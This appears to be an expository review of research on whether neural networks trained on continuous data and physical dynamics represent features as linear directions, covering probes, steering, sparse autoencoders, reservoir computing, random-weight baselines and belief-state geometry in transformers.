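# Does the linear representation hypothesis hold for continuous-valued sequence models and physical dynamics?

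## The hypothesis and what continuous data change

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks encode features of their input as directions in the space of their internal activations. If a network encodes the language of a text this way, a French sentence and its English translation produce activation vectors that differ mainly along one fixed direction. The idea goes back to word embeddings, which assign a vector to every word. Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 that "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as though a single offset represented gender across the vocabulary. The phrase became common after Elhage and colleagues stated the idea for neural networks in general in 2022. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

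Most of the evidence comes from language models, and most of the features studied are categories, such as French or English, male or female, and true or false. Other networks take in continuous values, such as electricity demand, wind speed or the position of a falling ball. Their features of interest are mostly quantities, for which it is less clear what the hypothesis predicts. In both cases, if features are directions, one can read a feature from the network's internal state with a dot product and edit it with an addition. A stronger claim, made in 2026 about one time-series model, is that the network separates complex dynamics into "atomic signals", which are elementary, separately controllable components. Establishing this would require showing not only that features are directions but also that the components are identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions determine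 them uniquely.

### The basic terms

At each layer, a network produces a vector of d numbers, called the activation, for each position of the input (a word, a time step or a grid cell). In the Llama-2 language models, d ranges from 4,096 to 8,192. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a trend, a frequency or a vortex. If the hypothesis is right, a feature varies along a direction, which is a fixed vector in activation space.

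To find out whether activations carry a feature, researchers usually fit a linear probe. They freeze the network, run many inputs through it, save each activation h, and fit a regression or classifier of the form w·h + b to the known value of the feature. Then they score the probe on fresh inputs. For a quantity, the usual score is R², the share of the variance that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A good score means that the information is present and easy to extract, but it doesn't show that later layers extract it. A network with random weights can sometimes score well too, so untrained baselines are needed.

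Steering and ablation test whether the network uses what the probe found. In steering, the experimenter adds a vector to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the output changes in the predicted way. In ablation, the experimenter removes a component or feature, often by replacing it with zero or its average value, and measures the effect.

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions but far more that are nearly perpendicular, and interference between features stays small if few are active at once. The activation is then a sum h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …, with most of the coefficients f equal to zero. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network used to recover the terms of this sum. It approximates each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary,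 and is trained to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of directions in use. Training uses no labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each dictionary element responds to. An SAE also returns directions whatever the activations look like, so finding them is weak evidence that the original network represents features as directions.

Storing a feature linearly doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can recover it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats linear storage and linear recovery as separate claims. If only k of m features are active at a time, classical results in compressed sensing show that a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough to store them all, provided the decoder can be non-linear.

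### One name, several hypotheses

The usual wording of the hypothesis doesn't specify how many features it covers. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form, in which some or many features are directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. He thought the weak form was well supported but the strong form was speculative, because finding many linear features is not strong evidence that there are no nonlinear ones. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and that "is wrong" would have been a better title. He was most critical of versions that also require each feature to match a concept humans can understand, but he remained sceptical of the version without that requirement.

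Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, took up the other loose word, "linear", and found three uses of it:

- Subspace: the differences between paired items that differ only in the concept (man and woman, king and queen) all lie along one line.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept.
- Intervention: adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

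Park and colleagues then prove how the three forms connect in a language model's last layer. The model turns the context into a vector λ, has a vector γ for each candidate word, and gives each word a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ). The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore λ·(γ_queen − γ_king). If the difference for every such pair is a positive multiple of one vector γ_W, the log-odds equal a constant times λ·γ_W, which is a linear probe, so the subspace form implies the measurement form. Steering uses a different vector, λ_W, which has a positive dot product with γ_W and a zero dot product with the corresponding vector of every concept that can vary independently of W. Adding λ_W to the context vector raises the odds of "queen" without changing the odds of French over English. They also construct a "causal inner product", a way of measuring angles under which the probe vector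 and the steering vector coincide.

A probe fitted to data can fall short of the ideal in this account by picking up correlated concepts. Park and colleagues point out that a probe for French could pick up some maleness if French texts were disproportionately about men. This concern is, if anything, greater for physical data, because physical laws make temperature, pressure and wind correlated.

Little of the theory carries over directly to continuous data, because the proofs concern binary concepts, pairs of words, and a final layer that ranks a vocabulary. A model that outputs a pressure field has no vocabulary to rank, and a frequency of 3 Hz has a continuum of alternatives instead of a single counterpart like "queen" for "king". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), a follow-up by Park and colleagues, extends the theory to features without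 a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and represents categorical concepts as polytopes (solids with flat faces), but it still deals with categories. Lee and colleagues observe that even for language models, the theorems cover the last layer, while the clearest experimental results come from the middle ones. Outside the theorems, the three forms of the hypothesis need separate tests, because a model can satisfy one form without satisfying another.

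Lee and colleagues emphasize another problem with the weak form, which is that no result could refute it. If a feature turns out to be non-linear, a defender can answer that the hypothesis only claims some features are linear, and this isn't one of them. They propose that every claim specify one model, one location inside it, one feature and one dataset. A network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, which Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023, shows how much the description of the feature can matter. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, which on its own would suggest a failure of linearity. Probes on the same network for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% at the fourth layer. The dataset matters too. GloVe word vectors reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in one test and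 under 30% in a larger one.

Lee and colleagues define linear representation in two steps. A feature is linearly represented at a location if, for some matrix W and offset b, Wh + b predicts the feature with an average error below a stated tolerance over the chosen dataset. The network uses that representation if a specified intervention on it produces the corresponding change in the output. The choice of tolerance matters a good deal when the feature is a continuous quantity.

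Yao, Li and Liu (2026) divide the hypothesis differently in a second paper from that year, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they count as the same. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and a feature's steering vector and probe weights are both (1, 1). Now multiply the first coordinate by ten everywhere, and let the next layer's weights undo the change so that the network's outputs stay the same. The steering vector becomes (10, 1), but the probe weights become (0.1, 1), because the probe has to divide out the factor of ten to give the same reading. The angle between them is now about 79°. Steering vectors and probe weights are different kinds of object, even though both can be stored as arrays of the same size, because they transform differently. When activations change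 from h to Ah + t, a steering vector v becomes Av and probe weights w become the inverse transpose of A applied to w.

Yao and colleagues sort measurements by which linear transformations leave them unchanged. Any invertible linear transformation preserves the number of dimensions a feature spans. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve cosines and angles, and uniform scaling changes lengths, including the strength of a steering vector. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained set of weights is a fact about that network, but argue that any broader claim requires showing that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs, which researchers rarely do. That seems right, and it matters for any study that reuses probe weights as steering vectors.

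### When the feature is a quantity

A binary feature has only two values, and two points always lie on a line. Changing the labels from 0 and 1 to −5 and 12 only stretches and shifts them, so a linear probe that works for one labelling works for the other. A continuous quantity can also be relabelled non-linearly, so the choice of scale matters. Suppose a network stores the logarithm of a frequency f along a direction w, so that h = log(f)·w. A linear probe can recover log f exactly, but it recovers f poorly over a wide range. An experimenter who tested only f might therefore report a non-linear representation, even though the representation is linear in log f. Steering is affected too, because adding a fixed multiple of w multiplies the frequency by a constant factor, whereas in a linear code for f it would add a constant number of hertz. A quantity may thus be linear in one parametrisation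 and not in another, and the Othello stones show a similar effect with discrete values.

A variable can also be linearly readable when the activations lie on a curve. Suppose h = t·u + t²·v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. The dot product of h with u is exactly t, but the activations trace a parabola as t varies. Adding u to the activation for t = 3, to steer it to t = 4, gives 4u + 9v, whereas the actual activation for t = 4 is 4u + 16v. A probe along u reads 4 from both, but any later layer that reads the v component of the steered activation gets 9, the value for t = 3. So a linear probe can be perfectly accurate even when steering along its direction puts the network into states that no input would produce.

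Periodic quantities are harder still, and physical dynamics are full of them. Let a network encode the phase p of an oscillation as

h(p) = cos(p)·u + sin(p)·v

with u and v orthonormal again. As p runs from 0° to 360°, the activation goes once round a circle of radius 1. A probe along u recovers cos(p) exactly and a probe along v recovers sin(p) exactly, and from the pair one can compute the phase. No single direction gives p round the full circle. The projection onto any one direction has the form R·cos(p − q), with R and q fixed by the direction, and this rises and falls again within each cycle, so almost every value it takes occurs at two different phases.

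A regression for p itself can mislead, though, because it partly succeeds. With phases spread evenly from −180° to 180°, the best linear probe predicts 2·sin(p) in radians and has an R² of 6/π², about 0.61. Someone could easily report that as a moderately good linear representation. If the data cover only phases from −30° to 30°, the same regression for the same model, location and feature has an R² above 0.999, because a short arc is nearly straight.

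Steering goes wrong in a more visible way. Here is the effect of adding u at four points of the cycle.

| Phase before | Activation before | Activation after | Phase after | Length after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | u | 2u | 0° | 2 |
| 90° | v | u + v | 45° | 1.41 |
| 180° | −u | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| 270° | −v | u − v | 315° | 1.41 |

At 90°, the addition moves the phase to 45° and lengthens the vector to 1.41. At 0°, it leaves the phase unchanged and doubles the length. At 180°, it reduces the vector to zero. If the network also stores the oscillation's amplitude in the vector's length, which would be natural, the edit corrupts the amplitude along with the phase.

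A rotation in the plane of u and v advances the phase by a fixed amount. Adding a fixed vector does not, because the vector needed depends on the starting point. Advancing by 90° requires adding v − u when starting from 0°, and −u − v when starting from 90°. A rotation is a linear operation, a multiplication by a matrix, so calling this code non-linear without qualification would be misleading. In the terms of Park and colleagues, the measurement form holds for the pair cos(p) and sin(p) but fails for p, and the intervention form fails for any fixed vector. The subspace form holds only if a plane is allowed in place of a line.

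*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multidimensional feature as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are an example of independent parts, and breeds of dog, each with its own axis, are an example of parts that are never active together. The phase circle can't be split in either way. Its two coordinates are uncorrelated but far from independent, since if one is 1, the other must be 0. Any straight line meets the circle in at most two points, so there is no axis along which the feature is usually inactive. The circle is therefore irreducibly two-dimensional. Engels and colleagues still call such a feature linear because it lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, so it contradicts only versions of the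 hypothesis that require one dimension per feature. The circle's roundness depends on the choice of coordinates. An invertible linear change of coordinates can turn it into an ellipse, which preserves the plane and the linear readout but changes the lengths in the table.

### Continuous quantities in language models

Language models represent some quantities, and research on those representations supplied most of the methods later applied to physical data. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of places, people, works and news events through the Llama-2 models and saved the activation at the last token of each name. They then fitted ridge regressions (linear probes with a penalty on large weights) to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. To check linearity, they also fitted a small neural network (an MLP with 256 hidden units). If it predicted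 much better than the linear probe, the activations would contain information in a nonlinear form that the linear probe missed.

A linear probe could place every city at the centre of its country even if the model had only a separate yes-or-no feature for each country and no representation of location. The probe would just give each country feature a weight equal to that country's latitude. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark withheld whole blocks from the probe's training data, such as all the places in one country or all the deaths in one century, and tested the probe on those blocks. Their error measure is the share of entities whose predicted position is closer to the target's true position than the target's own prediction is, and chance is 0.5. The figures are for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters.

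| Data | R², linear probe | R², MLP probe | Error, block in training | Error, block withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places, world | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places, United States | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places, New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
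| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The MLP probe gains almost nothing over the linear probe. That comparison needs caution, however, because the MLP does worse in several cases, which suggests that it was overfitting and was a poor test for curvature. Withholding blocks of data barely raises the error for dates but more than doubles it for the world map, where the probes put unseen countries in roughly the right relative position but not the right absolute one. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a learned map and don't claim to have excluded a hierarchy of regional yes-or-no features. Longitude is also an angle, and a linear probe for it presumably works as well as it does because few of the places lie near the line in the Pacific where 180° east meets 180° west.

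They have less evidence that the models use the probe directions. They found single neurons with weights similar to those directions, including one in the smallest model whose activity correlates at 0.77 with the release dates of artworks. Pinning that neuron to different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, a film and a book.

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for circular features, which represent quantities that repeat, such as the day of the week. An SAE could represent a circle with two dictionary elements that span its plane, but both would be active nearly all the time, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Training tends instead to produce many elements spread over the plane, with high cosine similarity to one another. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped similar elements into clusters and inspected what each cluster reconstructs.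 In GPT-2, three of the clusters show the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. Counts of SAE features can therefore mislead, because one circular quantity can appear as many apparently separate features.

They then tested whether models use the circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answers 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B answers 29 and 143 correctly. To intervene, they trained a probe to map activations to the point [cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)] for weekday number a, which is the worked example's phase code with seven stops. They replaced that point with the one for another day and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as strongly as swapping in the entire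 activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but answers only 8 of 49 and 10 of 144 correctly, so it forms the representation without using it for this task.

The days of the week give only seven points on a circle, which is not enough to show that a model represents a continuous quantity. Engels and colleagues address this with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", whose activations in Mistral 7B shift towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively. This evidence is a plot of projections rather than an intervention, but it is consistent with a representation that interpolates between days. They were also puzzled to find so few interpretable features of this kind. The three circles rank 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 clusters on their irreducibility score, and it is unclear what, if anything, the other high-scoring clusters represent.

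Such a shape, a smooth curve or surface on which the activations for one feature lie, is called a representation manifold. Modell and colleagues studied these manifolds in 2025, and Lee and colleagues list both their work and that of Engels and colleagues under circular representations of days and months. Lee and colleagues also list spirals, which Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in 2025 for the numbers in two-digit addition. So before anyone probed a weather model, it was already well documented that some quantities in language models follow a line and others need at least a plane.

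### The models that take continuous data

Researchers have since looked for linear features of continuous data and dynamics in networks that differ considerably in their inputs and outputs.

- Small transformers and recurrent networks learn artificial sequence tasks, where the experimenter knows exactly what the network ought to keep track of.
- Transformers trained on oscillators and orbits predict the next state of systems whose equations fit on one line.
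- Time-series foundation models, among them MOMENT and Chronos, pretrain on many numerical series so that they can forecast new ones without retraining.
- Walrus is a physics foundation model: it pretrains on simulations of many physical systems, fluids above all, and predicts their next state.
- GraphCast forecasts the weather over the whole globe.
- Video models learn from footage of moving objects, with no access to the positions and velocities behind the pixels.

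## Why linear readout appears, with and without training

A high R² from a linear probe may mean that training put the feature in the network, or that any large network fed the same signal would give a similar score, trained or not. There are mathematical reasons to expect training to represent features as directions, at least in the last layer. But a branch of machine learning gets accurate linear readouts from networks whose internal weights are random, so we can't tell from the probe score alone which explanation is right.

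### Models trained with softmax and cross-entropy

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why next-word prediction leads models to represent concepts as directions. In their simplified model of language, each word corresponds to a unique combination of binary concepts, such as royal or not royal and male or female. A context settles some of the concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender, so the next word could be "king" or "queen". The last layer has the same form as in Park and colleagues' theorems, with word probabilities proportional to exp(λ·γ). Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log of the probability given to the correct word.

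Their first argument uses only the contexts that leave gender open. Suppose the model has learned that the odds of male over female in these contexts don't depend on the other concepts, as would be true if all the concepts were independent. The log-odds are again dot products, λ·(γ_king − γ_queen) for "king" over "queen" and λ·(γ_man − γ_woman) for "man" over "woman". Under this assumption they are equal for every such λ, so the difference between the two offsets is perpendicular to all of those context vectors. The two offsets are therefore the same vector within the space that the contexts span. Jiang and colleagues concede that equal odds in every context is a strong assumption for real language.

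The second argument drops that assumption and relies on gradient descent. Some contexts determine gender, and in those a word of the wrong gender should have zero probability. An exponential approaches zero only as its exponent goes to minus infinity, so training keeps lengthening the offset between "king" and "queen". If two context vectors are held fixed, one for a male context and one for a female context, the offset must have a large positive dot product with the first and a large negative one with the second, which is a binary classification problem. Gradient descent on an exponential loss is known to converge in direction to the separator with the widest margin. The offset between "man" and "woman" is trained against the same two context vectors, so it converges to the same direction wherever it started. If the context vectors are also trained, from suitable starting values, the offset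 between them aligns with that direction too.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on simulated data with three to seven binary concepts, linked by random graphs with random probabilities. The average cosine between word-vector offsets for the same concept was between 0.972 and 0.997. There is no reason to expect equal odds in random graphs, so gradient descent is the more likely cause. In Llama-2, the offset between French and Spanish sentences was more similar to the matching word offset than to unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues attribute the lower cosines to the complexity of natural language and to the possibility that abstract concepts don't fit in one dimension.

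Among forecasting models, the first Chronos models are the closest match. They round each value to one of a fixed set of bins and train with cross-entropy, as though the bins were words, so their last layer has the form the theorems assume. But neighbouring bins differ by a small step along a scale, and no two bins differ only in one binary concept, so the theorems apply to Chronos only by analogy. As Lee and colleagues point out, the theorems also cover only the last layer, like those of Park and colleagues.

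### Models trained on squared error

Many forecasting models output numbers directly, and some, including MOMENT and GraphCast, train on squared error. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) studied such networks in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*. The prediction is Wh + b, where h is the activation in the last hidden layer, and training minimises the squared error plus weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights).

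With this design, the measurement form of the hypothesis holds for the target by construction. The prediction is a linear function of h, so if the prediction is accurate, a linear probe for the target will be accurate too. For example, finding tomorrow's temperature with a linear probe on the last layer of a good weather model only confirms that the model forecasts temperature well.

Andriopoulos and colleagues found something more specific, which they call neural regression collapse. When the target consists of n numbers, the activations shrink during training onto an n-dimensional subspace, the one spanned by the rows of W. For a single target, this is a line. To explain it, they analysed a simplified problem in which the activations are free variables with a penalty on their size. Any component of h perpendicular to the rows of W has no effect on the prediction but adds to the penalty,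 so the best solution has no such component. With one target y, whose average is ȳ, the solution is

h = k·(y − ȳ)·e

where k is a constant and e is a unit vector that could point anywhere. The activation moves along a line in proportion to the target, which is as linear as a representation can be. With several targets, the angles between the rows of W depend on how the targets covary, and uncorrelated targets get perpendicular rows.

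The experiments covered six datasets with one to three targets each: the joint torques of three simulated robots, two versions of a driving dataset (speed alone, and speed with steering angle), and people's ages from photographs. Collapse occurred in all six, but not when the weight decay was zero. This is consistent with the theory, since without a penalty the perpendicular part of h can take any value. The training runs were also unusually long. The network for one of the robots made 1.5 million passes through 1,000 examples. Large forecasting models make far fewer passes through far more data, so they may not collapse completely.

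Where collapse does occur, it makes anything other than the target harder to probe. Suppose a network predicts only the next position of a ball. It needs the velocity to do this, but a fully collapsed last layer would contain only the next position. A probe there could only estimate the velocity from that position. A failed probe in the last layer is therefore poor evidence that the network never represented the velocity.

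Collapse is also a much weaker restriction when the target has many dimensions. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) trained small PatchTST transformers to predict 96 to 720 future values at once, using squared error and no weight decay. Confining the features to a 720-dimensional subspace would not constrain them much, and there is no reason to expect collapse without weight decay. With weight decay, the simplified theory predicts that combinations of targets with very little variance drop out of the features. Consecutive values of a smooth series are strongly correlated, so a regularised forecaster might use far fewer dimensions than it has outputs.

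Neither argument covers the middle layers, which researchers probe most. There is an informal reason to expect some linearity there too. A transformer layer starts by taking dot products with its input, so it can easily use a feature stored along a direction. But it can also use a curved representation, because its later steps are nonlinear.

### Accurate readouts from random networks

In reservoir computing, a signal drives a large recurrent network (the reservoir) whose weights are random and never change. Training fits only a linear readout of the reservoir's state. Lu, Pathak and colleagues (2017), in *Reservoir observers*, used this to infer unmeasured variables. They fitted the readout using an initial period in which every variable was measured. After that, the reservoir received only some of the variables, and the readout estimated the others.

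Pathak (2019), in *Machine Learning Approaches for Data-Driven Analysis and Forecasting*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on this work, gives the details. At each time step, the reservoir's state r, a vector with one number per node, changes according to

r(t + Δt) = (1 − α)·r(t) + α·tanh(A·r(t) + W_in·u(t) + ξ)

where u is the measured input, A and W_in are random matrices, α controls how quickly the state changes, and ξ is a constant. The estimate of the missing variables is W_out·r(t) + c, and ridge regression chooses W_out and c. This is the procedure for fitting a linear probe, with the state of a random network in place of trained activations.

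The Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, shows why this can succeed. Its three variables obey

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The test in *Time Shifts to Reduce the Size of Reservoir Computers* (2022) is to feed x to the reservoir and have the readout supply z. The first equation rearranges to y = x + (dx/dt)/10, so y is a linear function of x and its rate of change. Substituting this into the second equation gives

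z = 27 − (1.1·dx/dt + 0.1·d²x/dt²)/x

whenever x isn't zero. The recent history of x therefore determines z, but getting z out of it requires memory, for the two derivatives, and a nonlinear operation, for the division. A reservoir has both. The term A·r(t) carries traces of earlier inputs forward, and the tanh makes each node respond nonlinearly. Because the weights are random, each node also responds differently. With suitable settings, the state forgets where it started and depends only on the input's history. A few thousand nodes then provide a few thousand different functions of that history, and a weighted sum of them can approximate a wide range of other functions, including the one for z.

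No part of the reservoir is designed to represent z. With a new readout, the same reservoir can serve as an observer for a different system. Pathak mentions that researchers have used a bucket of water as a reservoir for other tasks.

The method works only if the measured variables contain enough information to determine the missing ones, a condition Lu and colleagues call observability. In the Lorenz system, which they use as an example, this condition fails for x if only z is measured. If x and y both change sign, all three equations still hold and z is unchanged. Two trajectories with opposite values of x can therefore produce identical records of z, and no method could tell them apart. The best guess for x is always zero, which gives an R² of 0. The product xy, however, equals dz/dt + (8/3)z, so it can be read linearly from z and its rate of change.

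Lu and colleagues also tried the method on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes a chaotic field that varies along a line. In Pathak's account, the simulation has 65 grid points, the reservoir receives the values at one to eight of them, and the readout estimates the rest. The accuracy measures are the correlation and the root-mean-square error between the estimated and true fields. *Reservoir observer enhanced with residual calibration and attention mechanism* (Liu, Xiao and Chu, 2026) reports that the accuracy of reservoir observers can vary considerably with the choice of input variable, and that in the worst cases the estimates are unreliable. The paper relates this to transfer entropy, which measures how much the past of one variable helps to predict another. The score of a linear readout therefore depends heavily on the input signal, even when the network is untrained.

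An untrained forecasting transformer is not recurrent, but it passes a window of past values through many random nonlinear functions, so its activations may support the same kind of readout. If z can be read out linearly from a transformer trained only on x, that alone does not show that training produced a representation of the hidden variable, because the same readout might well work on a random network.

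### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with SAEs. They trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of them. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. Another replaced all the weights except the word embeddings in the same way, and a third was the model before its first training step. They also included a control that kept the trained weights but replaced the embedding of each word with fresh noise at every occurrence.

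To score each feature, a language model read passages in which the feature was active and wrote an explanation of it. It then saw passages with certain words marked and judged, from the explanation alone, whether the feature was active on those words. In many settings, features from the randomised models scored about as well as those from the trained ones, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider for the smallest models than for the larger ones. By standard measures, SAEs also often reconstructed the activations of trained and randomised models similarly well.

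Features from randomised models tended to respond to one word or a handful of words, at every depth. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to explain, so it scores well even though the network has computed nothing interesting.

Heap and colleagues suggest a simple way that random weights could produce such features. Suppose the input is already in superposition, as a sparse sum f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … of directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives f₁(Wv₁) + f₂(Wv₂) + …, which has the same coefficients along new directions. An SAE can then recover structure that was already in the data. In toy experiments, random networks with nonlinear layers sometimes made their inputs look even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in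 the transformers, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

It isn't clear how far this carries over to continuous data. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. They suggest that words are sparse in a way that matches their meaning, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a fork, need not be rare. The recurring patterns in a temperature field may or may not be sparse, so the comparison between trained and random networks needs to be repeated for each kind of data.

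### Controls for a probing result

Suppose someone trains a transformer to forecast the Lorenz variable x from its past values, and a linear probe on a middle layer then predicts z with a high R². The following controls would help establish what the network has learned.

- **An untrained baseline.** The same probe goes on the same architecture with random weights, over several random seeds. What counts as evidence of learning is the margin between the trained and untrained scores, as in the comparison that researchers made with a randomly initialised GraphCast. The scale of the random weights matters. Heap and colleagues' randomised models resembled the trained ones more closely when their weights matched the trained weights in size than when they came from the original initialisation, so it is worth trying both.
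- **A probe on raw inputs.** This probe gets the same window of past values as the network. Two successive values of x, close together in time, are enough for it to recover y almost exactly, so finding y in a hidden layer would mean very little. Finding z would mean more, because z is not a linear function of the window.
- **A nonlinear probe.** Gurnee and Tegmark ran one on the activations. Run on the raw inputs as well, it shows how much information was available to begin with. If z is hard to read linearly from the inputs but easy to read linearly from the activations, and the untrained network does clearly worse, then training has made z more linear.
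- **Shuffled labels.** A linear regression with 4,096 activations and 8,192 examples will explain about half the variance of pure noise in the data used to fit it. Testing on fresh examples normally exposes this, but neighbouring time steps are nearly identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the test examples in the training set. Shuffling the labels one by one would hide the leak, because near-copies would no longer have similar labels. Labels from an independent simulation are better, since they vary just as smoothly but have nothing to do with the activations.
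- **Held-out regimes.** The test data should include conditions that the probe never saw. If the 28 in the Lorenz equations becomes 35, the 27 in the formula for z becomes 34. A readout that had learned the original formula perfectly would then be too low by 7 everywhere. To pass, the activations would have to reflect the change in the parameter as well as the history of x.
- **An intervention.** According to the equations, raising z by 1 lowers the second derivative of x by 10x. If the network uses z, steering z upwards should therefore bend the forecast down when x is positive and up when x is negative, by a predictable amount. Yıldırım cites Heap and colleagues' result as a reason to judge SAE features by their effect on forecasts, and the same reasoning applies to probes. In a reservoir observer, no later computation depends on the estimate of z, so even a perfect readout would fail this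 test.

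## Two sequence tasks with opposite results: belief states and stored sequences

With artificial data, an experimenter can calculate exactly what a network has to keep track of and then check whether the network represents it linearly. Two groups did this in 2024 and got opposite results. One found that transformers trained to predict random sequences represent a set of probabilities linearly. The other found that small recurrent networks trained to memorise sequences use a code that a linear probe can't read. Both tasks use discrete tokens as inputs, but the probabilities in the first task are continuous.

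### Belief states

A hidden Markov process moves at random among a few states and emits a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained transformers on two such processes. The first, Mess3, has three states, each with a matching token (A, B or C). At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, or each of the other tokens with probability 0.075.

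The best an observer can do is work out how probable each hidden state is, given the tokens so far. These probabilities make up the belief state, η. When a token x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T(x) is the probability that a process in state i moves to state j and emits x.

Before any token arrives, the three states are equally likely. If the first token is A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Suppose the second token is B. The process may have moved before emitting it, so the probability of the first state is now 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.7725, and the other two have probability 0.1138 each. Multiplying these by the chance that each state emits B (0.075, 0.85 and 0.075) gives 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085. Dividing by their sum, 0.1632, gives the new belief, (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).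 Because of this division, the belief is not simply a weighted sum of the tokens seen so far.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy inside the original. Applying the three maps repeatedly, in every possible order, produces a fractal. The theory predicts that the activations should contain this fractal.

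### Recovering the beliefs from a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer only to predict the next token, using four layers, 64-dimensional activations and a context of ten tokens. They then ran every possible input through it, calculated the correct belief for each, and used linear regression to predict that belief from the final layer's activations. The predicted points reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02.

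The error fell steadily during training, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the fit. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs did about as well on the other 80%. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle.

The Mess3 result could also be explained by the network representing only its next-token prediction. In this process, the next-token probabilities are an invertible linear function of the belief, so a probe that can read one can read the other. The probe's success still isn't guaranteed, because a softmax output makes the logarithms of the probabilities linear in the last activations, not the probabilities themselves.

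The second process, RRXOR, has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the network must remember the first bit to predict the third. No single layer represented the belief states well, but a regression on the activations of all the layers together recovered them. Distances between the represented beliefs matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. Probing one layer at a time would have suggested that the network had no linear representation of the beliefs.

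A linear representation is mathematically convenient because the probability of any future string of tokens is a linear function of the belief. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) notes that two contexts with nearby beliefs must therefore lead to similar predictions. But good prediction doesn't require linearity, so the linear representation is something that training happened to produce. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, with weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand, that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

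### Other architectures and large language models

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, repeated the experiment with transformers and three types of recurrent network (LSTMs, GRUs and plain RNNs) on four processes. They recovered the beliefs linearly in all 16 combinations of network and process, while networks with random weights gave a much worse fit. The result therefore can't be explained by random weights alone, as it can for reservoirs.

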